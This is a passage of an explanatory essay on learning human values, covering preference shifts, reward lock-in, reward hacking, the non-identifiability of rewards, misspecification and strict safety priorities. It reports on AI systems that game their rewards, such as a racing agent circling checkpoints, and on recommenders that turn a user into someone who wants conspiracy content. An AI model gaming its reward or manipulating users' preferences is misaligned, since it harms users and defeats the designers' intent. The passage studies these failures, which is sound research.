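In Becker and Murphy's theory, a person chooses her own habits. A recommender system, which picks the videos or posts she sees, can also affect what she comes to want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. It also mentions models in which preferences switch abruptly from one pattern to another. If such changes are large, there may be no single utility function for a learner to infer from all of someone's choices.

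*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem by adding a person's *cognitive state*, meaning anything that affects how she evaluates outcomes, to the standard model of reinforcement learning. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move her from one state to another.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially values each showing at −100, but one showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each at 100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his original state.

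Suppose the system tries to maximise Bob's reward as he judges it at each moment. Over three steps, always showing him conspiracy theories gives a total reward of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and never showing them gives 0. So with more than two steps, the system turns him into someone who wants conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, since their reward is usually the user's clicks at each moment.

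Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this if he starts in his original state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first interacts with him, it will act to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, and worry that a therapy chatbot might similarly reinforce unhealthy ways of thinking that a patient would otherwise come to question.

They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that it often recommends doing nothing. Part of the difficulty is that the mathematics doesn't determine which of Bob's states deserves more weight. If the system offered him exercise classes that he hated at first and later loved, the numbers could be identical, but many people would then give more weight to his later preferences.

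An earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), offers a partial remedy. Its method predicts how a recommender would change users' preferences before it is deployed, and penalises shifts too far from a baseline the designers consider safe. One baseline is a user's initial preferences, and another is what they would have become with random recommendations. In simulations, penalised recommenders kept preferences significantly closer to these baselines. But nobody can observe a real user's preferences directly, so the method relies on a model of how preferences produce choices, and an error in that model could look like a change in preferences.

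Experiments on people find real but small shifts. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues reordered the posts that about 1,250 American users of X saw for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Showing people fewer hostile political posts made them about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and showing them more had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that a ranking system can change people's attitudes, but it doesn't show how long the changes last or whether larger doses would produce anything as sudden as Bob's conversion.

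### Putting history into the outcome

Economists can reply, as in Ana's case, that describing each outcome more fully often restores a stable utility function. The office worker has a fixed, smooth utility over her clothes and her colleagues' clothes, and the coffee drinker has one over today's cups and her stock.

This works for the coffee drinker because she would rank combinations of cups and stock the same way on any day. It doesn't work for Bob. Before his conversion, he wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Afterwards, he wants it always to show them, even if he stops being one. His ranking of complete histories has reversed, so no single utility function over histories represents his preferences both before and after. The economist can write down one function for each cognitive state and predict Bob's choices perfectly, but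 Carroll and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle which function the system should serve.

Even where the reply works, it requires much more data. Suppose an economist wants to know how much coffee the woman drinks at each of ten prices. If the answer also depends on ten levels of her stock and ten levels of her colleagues' consumption, the economist has to observe 1,000 combinations instead of ten. If it depends on exactly which of the past 30 days she drank coffee, there are more than a billion possible histories at each price, and she will experience very few of them.

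Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describes a hypothetical AI assistant that learns from people who review conference papers. Reviewers with many papers become less willing to take on another, so the course adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model that lowers a reviewer's utility in proportion to her workload. The extra term makes the model describe overworked reviewers better, but estimating it requires more data. The assistant also affects the data it receives. If it learns mostly from people who write long reviews, it helps them most, so they use it more and supply still more of its data.

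The richer description also makes the theory harder to refute. In the earlier example, a shopper contradicted herself by buying 2 kilos each of apples and bread on Monday and 3 kilos of bread on Friday. If outcomes include everything she has eaten before, the contradiction disappears, because she had eaten more meals by Friday and Monday's outcome was no longer available. With a full enough history, no outcome is ever available twice, and any record of purchases satisfies GARP.

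To keep the theory testable, economists have to restrict how the past can matter, as Becker and Murphy did by summarising past consumption in a single stock. Their model makes the testable prediction that news of a future price rise reduces consumption today. But Auld and Grootendorst found in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (2004) that milk, eggs and oranges also appear addictive when the usual statistical test is applied to national or regional totals. Consumption of many goods changes slowly for reasons unrelated to habit, and in this test the slow change looks like the effect of a stock. More convincing evidence comes from changing a person's past directly, for example by paying randomly chosen people to go without coffee for a month and then comparing how much coffee they drink with how much everyone else drinks at the same price.

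## What the assumption does to an AI that learns values

An economist who fits a smooth utility curve across a threshold predicts choices badly near the threshold and well elsewhere. An AI system that uses the same curve to select actions can do much worse, because it may choose an outcome near the threshold, where the curve is wrong.

### Forecasters and optimisers

Suppose an assistant program sets how many hours of overtime a woman works each week, from 0 to 20. Each hour adds 1 to her utility. Beyond some limit, she has to break a promise to her family, which lowers her utility by 100 no matter how far past the limit she goes. The program's only information about the limit is that it lies between 9 and 11 hours, with every value equally likely.

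If her hours varied evenly from 0 to 20, a forecaster who treats the limit as 10 would misjudge only about one week in 40, because the true limit is half an hour away on average. But a program that maximises her utility on the same assumption chooses exactly 10 hours every week. This has an even chance of breaking the promise, so her expected utility is 10 − 50 = −40, whereas 9 hours would have given her a utility of 9 for certain.

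Estimation errors mislead an optimiser even when there is no threshold. Suppose 100 options are all worth 0, and a learner's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. A forecaster's errors average out, but an optimiser picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is about 2.5 on average, while the option is worth 0.

In *reward hacking*, software exploits errors in its reward function. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, mention an agent in a racing game that circles through checkpoints to collect points and never finishes the race. Self-driving cars rewarded for a high average speed might block the on-ramps to a motorway. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known cases come from rewards that are too high for some options. Rewards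 that are too low usually do less damage, because the optimiser avoids those options and loses only what it could have gained from them.

### Averaging over an unknown limit

The assistant does better if it averages over all the possible limits. At x hours, where x is between 9 and 11, the chance that she is past the limit is (x − 9)/2, so her expected utility is

x − 100 × (x − 9)/2.

Each hour past 9 adds 1 but subtracts 50, so the program stops at 9. The averaged curve has no jump, as in the case of the tenant whose rent the learner didn't know.

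Averaging protects the promise only if the program knows roughly how bad it is to break it. If it puts the harm at 1, each hour between 9 and 11 adds 1 and subtracts a half, so it goes straight through the limit to 20 hours. That would be the right choice if the harm really were 1. In general, the program compares stopping at 9 hours, which is worth 9, with going to 20, which is worth 20 minus the harm. Its choice therefore flips when its estimate of the harm passes 11:

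| Estimated harm | Hours chosen | Utility the program expects | Utility if the harm is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 19 | −80 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | −80 |
| 12 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 100 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The program stays below the limit if its estimate of the harm is large enough and its estimate of the harm's probability is accurate. Continuity can't keep it there, because the curve is continuous in all four rows. Even if the program's uncertainty about the limit followed a bell curve, making expected utility smooth everywhere, a program that put the harm at 1 would still choose 20 hours.

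Choices are a poor guide to that size, because when someone never wavers, the estimate depends heavily on the statistician's regulariser. A program can partly compensate by averaging over possible sizes too. If it gives a 98% probability to a harm of 1 and 2% to a harm of 1,000, the expected harm is 20.98 and it stops at 9 hours, whereas it would continue to 20 hours if it kept only the most likely value.

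### Values or mistakes

So far the program has lacked only some numbers, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour may not reveal even the direction of someone's preferences. They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns her rewards into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. The program sees only the actions.

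Suppose the tenant has $1,005 on the last day of the month, spends $10 on a taxi and can't pay the rent. One explanation is that she values the ride more than keeping the flat. Another is that her utility jumps at $1,000 but she forgot what day it was. A third is that she wants to lose the flat and paid the rent in earlier months by mistake. A system that accepts the first explanation leaves her alone, one that accepts the second reminds her next time, and one that accepts the third helps her get evicted.

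Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the rewards and always produce the observed behaviour. Assuming continuity doesn't solve this problem. A learner that assumes smooth utility can keep that assumption whatever it observes, since it can attribute any sudden change in behaviour to a mistake.

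Without assumptions about the planner, the system can't limit the damage very well either. Whatever it does, its loss is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function. For example, suppose one of two buttons is worth 1 and the other −1, and the system doesn't know which is which. Pressing the wrong one loses 2 compared with pressing the right one, which is the maximum loss. Choosing at random still loses 1 on average.

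Scientists usually deal with having too many explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Some absurd explanations add almost nothing to the behaviour. One says that the person wants nothing and simply acts as she does. Another says that she gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she does at each moment, and a third that she hates all her own actions and always picks the worst.
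3. A sensible explanation has to add a great deal. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's mistakes would have to include such details.
4. Reversing both the rewards and the planner gives the same behaviour at almost no cost in length. So even if the learner found the sensible explanation, simplicity would not favour it over its exact opposite.

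The argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a reward function are short. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol, but they would have to know that explanation already. The third step is weaker, a conjecture supported by how much people disagree about what is rational and how often philosophers and economists have failed to find a simple rule.

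The result also doesn't show that inferring values is impossible. People judge each other's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone, and that designers have to give a machine similar ones. In the discussion below *What is ambitious value learning?*, a commenter suggested learning mainly from what people say about how they want their lives to go. Someone replied that this assumes people aren't mistaken about that, which may be false. So the designers would still seem to be choosing a theory of human error, though probably a better one than most. Data on behaviour therefore can't show whether they chose well.

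### Almost the right theory of choice

Ideally, if designers chose a slightly wrong theory of how people act, the AI would learn only slightly wrong values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that the usual theories do not guarantee this. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently the functions rank ways of behaving. The distance is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are opposite.

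One of their theorems covers every theory in which behaviour changes continuously with rewards, including the logistic rule. Under any such theory, some reward functions are almost as far apart as possible but produce almost the same behaviour.

Suppose a person prefers A to B by a utility gap of 0.01. Under the logistic rule, she picks A 50.25% of the time. If she preferred B by 0.01, she would pick A 49.75% of the time. A program would need about 100,000 choices to tell these opposite preferences apart with a 5% chance of error either way. Opposite preferences can both be close to indifference, and continuity forces behaviour near indifference to be similar. Requiring the reward functions to have the same overall size doesn't help, because most of that size can come from rewards she gets whatever she does.

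Allowing jumps in the utility function wouldn't change this problem, because it concerns how behaviour depends on values, not how values depend on outcomes. If a theory assumes that people always choose the option they value most, behaviour does jump at indifference, and a single choice between A and B shows which one a person prefers. But under such a theory, if she always picks A from A, B and C, those choices never show how she ranks B and C.

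Mixing up A and B hardly matters if she is nearly indifferent, provided her noise is small compared with what is at stake. But a patient who doesn't understand two treatments may choose almost at random between them even though her life depends on the choice. A better remedy is to know in advance that the gap is large. If it is at least 1 in either direction, the majority of eleven choices is right at least 95% of the time. Skalse and Abate say that their measure of distance is strict, and that a different one may allow weaker guarantees.

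Two more of their theorems concern small errors about the facts of a person's situation. A program that assumes a bet has even odds can add a million to the reward for winning and subtract a million from the reward for losing without changing its predictions of her behaviour. If the chance of winning is really 51%, this change raises the bet's expected reward by 20,000. So the program can fit her choices perfectly and still badly misestimate what the bet is worth to her.

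The same happens when the program is wrong about her patience. Suppose it models her as giving each day a weight of 0.99 relative to the day before. A reward of 99 for entering a room and a penalty of 100 for leaving it a day later cancel out. If the true weight is 0.98, they add up to a gain of 1, and multiplying the reward and penalty by a million makes the gain a million. Skalse and Abate prove that no error in this weight is small enough to be safe if every reward function is possible.

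That last condition is the weak point of both theorems. If no reward can be larger than 10, a bet with odds of 51 to 49 can hide a difference of at most 0.2. Such a limit works like a limit on slope and seems reasonable for many everyday tasks, though the ranking can still be wrong when a person's real stakes are tiny. The designers also have to be sure that the true reward function is among those they allow, and a limit of 10 would exclude the broken promise.

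A program can be wrong about how reliably people choose the better option and still get their ranking of the options right. For the driver who avoided the school, the estimated value of avoiding it depended on her reliability, β, only because the program took the value of a minute as given. If the program learns the value of a minute from her choices too, halving β doubles both estimates and leaves their ratio unchanged.

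When the data come from many people, the majority's preferences may not form a consistent ranking. If three people rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function, smooth or not, can represent such a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, under a common model of random rankings, the probability of at least one such cycle approaches 1 very quickly as the number of responses grows.

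### Learning where the limits are

Some methods try to infer a person's limits directly. In *constraint inference*, a program assumes that the person maximises a known reward but refuses certain actions, and tries to infer which actions those are. Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry proposed a version that looks for the constraints that make the person's observed behaviour most probable.

If β is 1 and there is no constraint, the driver would take the 14-minute detour instead of the 10-minute route past the school only 1.8% of the time. A rule against passing the school removes the alternative and makes each detour about 56 times as probable. If she takes the detour every day for a month, the evidence for the rule is overwhelming. Avoiding a route is stronger evidence of a constraint the more likely she would otherwise be to take it, so the program learns almost nothing from the fact that she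 never takes a 30-minute route.

This method requires information about everything else she cares about. If the detour passes her favourite bakery and the program has no data on that, it will wrongly infer a rule about schools. A single exception, such as one trip past the school to get to a hospital, also contradicts the rule. Even perfect consistency doesn't prove there is a rule, since a large finite penalty can produce the same record.

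A *change-point model* instead allows the utility function to jump at an unknown place and estimates both the place and the size of the jump. Suppose the assistant is given that the woman's utility is 9 at 9 hours of overtime and −89 at 11. A learner that draws a straight line between these values estimates her utility at 10 hours as −40. A learner that assumes a jump somewhere between them calculates the same expected utility, so both stop at 9 hours. Assuming smoothness therefore does no harm here for a single decision.

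The assumption does harm when the program could ask her. The learner that assumes a straight line treats the value of 10 hours as already known, so it has no reason to ask. The learner that assumes a jump treats that value as either 10 or −90. If she can say whether 10 hours would break the promise, asking her raises her expected utility from 9 to 9.5, because half the time the program can safely go to 10. Each further question, aimed at the middle of the remaining range, adds half as much as the one before.

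Wrong answers make this slower. If she is wrong 10% of the time, the program shouldn't go to 10 hours after one answer that it is safe, because the remaining 10% risk means an average loss of 10. It needs the same answer three times, and the errors have to be independent. If she has misremembered what she promised, asking again won't help.

The assumed shape of the utility function also matters a great deal outside the range of the data. Suppose the program has only seen weeks of up to 9 hours, all of which went well. If it fits a straight line to them, it chooses 20 hours. A change-point model might instead give each further hour a 2% chance of reaching a limit with a harm of 100. The tenth hour then adds a benefit of 1 and an expected harm of 2, so the program stops at 9. If the chance were 0.5% per hour, it would also choose 20. The program can't learn from weeks of up to 9 hours which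 probability is right, so its choice depends on the designers' prior beliefs.

Data from near the threshold are therefore much more useful than data from elsewhere. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove this for a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. If failing to treat a real heart attack is 19 times as bad as treating a healthy patient, she should treat anyone with at least a 5% chance of having one. An observer who knows each patient's chance can infer her threshold from her decisions, and so learn how she weighs the two mistakes.

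If patients' chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, about 370 decisions are enough to place the threshold within one percentage point with 95% confidence. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes ten times as many decisions. If every case is clear, no number is enough. The doctor's decisions switch at the threshold even if her values are perfectly smooth. Laidlaw and Russell can sometimes recover the threshold even if she ignores relevant information, but when they don't know what she ignores, their proof needs a separate smoothness condition.

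We can also use the program's own plans to choose what to ask. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start with a reward function that a person wrote, let software optimise it, and ask people to compare the result with the behaviour of a safe reference system. If people prefer the reference, the method mostly lowers the reward for the rejected behaviour instead of raising it for the preferred one. The questions therefore target behaviour that exploits errors in the reward function. On tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, their method needed far fewer comparisons than methods that learn a reward function from scratch, though simulated judges gave the answers.

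For the woman working overtime, the program would propose 20 hours, learn that she prefers 9, and lower its estimate of how much she values 20. If it lowers the estimate only near 20, it will propose 18 next. Repeated proposals like these are fine if she only judges descriptions of possible weeks, but not if she has to live through them.

### Putting safety first

Designers can also avoid estimating the size of a harm by giving its prevention strict priority. If the assistant knew that the limit was between 9 and 11 hours, it would stop at 9 whether breaking the promise did 1, 100 or a million units of harm.

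Shakerinava and colleagues extend their two-part utility for catastrophes to sequences of decisions. They call the priority for avoiding catastrophe *Safety First*, and keep all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for safe lotteries. They also assume that what has already happened doesn't affect how the system ranks possible futures. If a step with reward r leads to a future with a chance q of catastrophe and a second part v, the value is

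(−q, (1 − q) × r + γ × v),

where γ is the weight on the future. For example, suppose the step pays 5, and what follows is a 10% chance of catastrophe and otherwise a reward of 20. With γ = 1, v is 18 and the value of the plan is (−0.1, 22.5). A plan with a 9% risk and no reward at all would be better.

Many engineers instead set a limit on risk, as in the taxi example, and call this a *constrained* process. Suppose the limit is 1%, and the system can choose between a safe option with no reward and one with a reward of 10 but a 2% risk. Its best plan is to choose between them by tossing a coin, which has a risk of exactly 1% and an average reward of 5. The best plan can also depend on where the system started. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that under strict priority, there is always a plan without randomness that is best from every starting point.

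The proof assumes that the system discounts the future in every part of the value. The formula above doesn't discount the chance of catastrophe, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover it. Discounting that chance would make the theorem apply, but the system would then prefer a slightly larger risk next year to a smaller one today, which is odd for a safety rule.

### Training a language model with priorities

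*SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) applies strict priority to chatbots. Its method, Self-Priority Alignment, uses no human labels. For each prompt, the model writes several responses, scores each from 1 to 10 for harmlessness and for helpfulness, and then writes an improved response. The method discards the prompt unless the improved response beats all the others on both scores. It also discards prompts where the scores vary too much or not at all. It then trains the model on pairs of responses to the remaining prompts, in which the preferred response is more harmless, or equally harmless and more helpful.

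These are the results for Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, on two sets of test prompts, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. Each cell gives harmlessness, then helpfulness:

| Version | SafeRLHF | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.62, 5.23 | 8.22, 6.09 |
| SPA | 9.90, 7.14 | 8.85, 6.22 |
| SPA with DPO as its training rule | 9.96, 5.80 | 8.35, 5.93 |
| Plain fine-tuning on the preferred responses | 9.68, 5.57 | 9.79, 3.20 |

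SPA improves on the original model in every column. But someone who gave harmlessness strict priority would choose the DPO version on SafeRLHF and plain fine-tuning on WildGuard. Huang and colleagues favour SPA because it does well on both scores, which is a reason to weigh the two against each other. The WildGuard result is also uncertain, because plain fine-tuning scored lower than SPA for harmlessness (7.46 against 8.22) when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the judge.

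The training also does little to enforce the priority. SPA gives more weight to pairs with a larger difference in total score. Suppose one response scores 9 for harmlessness and 5 for helpfulness, and another scores 7 and 7. Under strict priority, the first is better, but both total 14, so the pair has a weight of zero. Because the improved response has to score higher on both, no pair that includes it involves a conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness. SPA seems to work mainly by teaching the model to write responses that are better in both ways, which is useful but isn't strict priority.

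Huang and colleagues also prove that an ordinary utility function can represent their ranking. If scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, any weight above 20 on harmlessness is enough, because a one-point gain in harmlessness then outweighs any possible loss of helpfulness. As with the shopper who put apples first, a large finite weight has the same effect as a strict priority when the options are limited. Their claim that this guarantees training never trades safety for helpfulness holds only if the scores are accurate and the training finds the exact optimum.

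### When every action carries some risk

The main objection to strict priority is that the lower goal almost never counts, as with the woman who had to stay at home instead of meeting a friend. The assistant could stop at 9 hours only because it was certain that the limit was no lower. Suppose instead that its estimate of the limit follows a bell curve centred on 10 hours, with a standard deviation of half an hour. At 7 hours the chance of breaking the promise is about one in a billion, but at 6 it is lower still, so a program that puts the promise first schedules no overtime at all.

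| Rule | Hours chosen | Chance of breaking the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority for the promise | 0 | Practically none |
| Harm of 1,000,000 | 7.4 | 1 in 11 million |
| Accept a risk of up to 1 in a million | 7.6 | 1 in a million |
| Harm of 100 | 8.5 | 0.15% |
| Harm of 1 | 20 | Practically certain |

Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priority suits only goals that can't be traded off, and that such cases may be rare in practice. One fix is to add a *tolerance*, which treats small differences in risk as ties. SPA has one built in, because two responses with slightly different risks can both score 10 for harmlessness.

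A tolerance for small differences can make preferences circular. Suppose options A, B and C carry risks of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 in a million and have benefits of 0, 1 and 2. If the system ignores differences in risk of up to one in a million, it prefers B to A and C to B because of their benefits, but A to C because A is safer. It can avoid the cycle by choosing the most beneficial option whose risk is within one in a million of the safest available option's. It then picks B from all three but C if A is removed, so its choice depends on an option it wouldn't have picked.

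A probability cut-off, which treats every risk below some level as zero, lets many small risks add up. Its result also depends on how the designers describe the dangers. With a cut-off of one in a million, a self-driving car takes account of a 1.5-in-a-million risk of a crash. If its designers list crashes on wet roads and crashes on dry roads separately, at 0.75 in a million each, the car ignores both. A limit on total risk over the system's lifetime avoids this, but the system then has to decide how much of that risk to take on each task, and under that constraint its best policy may choose some actions at random.

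A large finite weight has none of these problems. In the table, the woman loses only about 1.1 hours of overtime when the harm is raised from 100 to a million, while lowering it from 100 to 1 results in a broken promise. So when designers don't know how bad a harm is, they should err towards a high figure, at least if the risk falls as quickly as it does here when the system holds back. They still have to choose the figure, and the choices of a person who has never broken a promise give only a lower bound.
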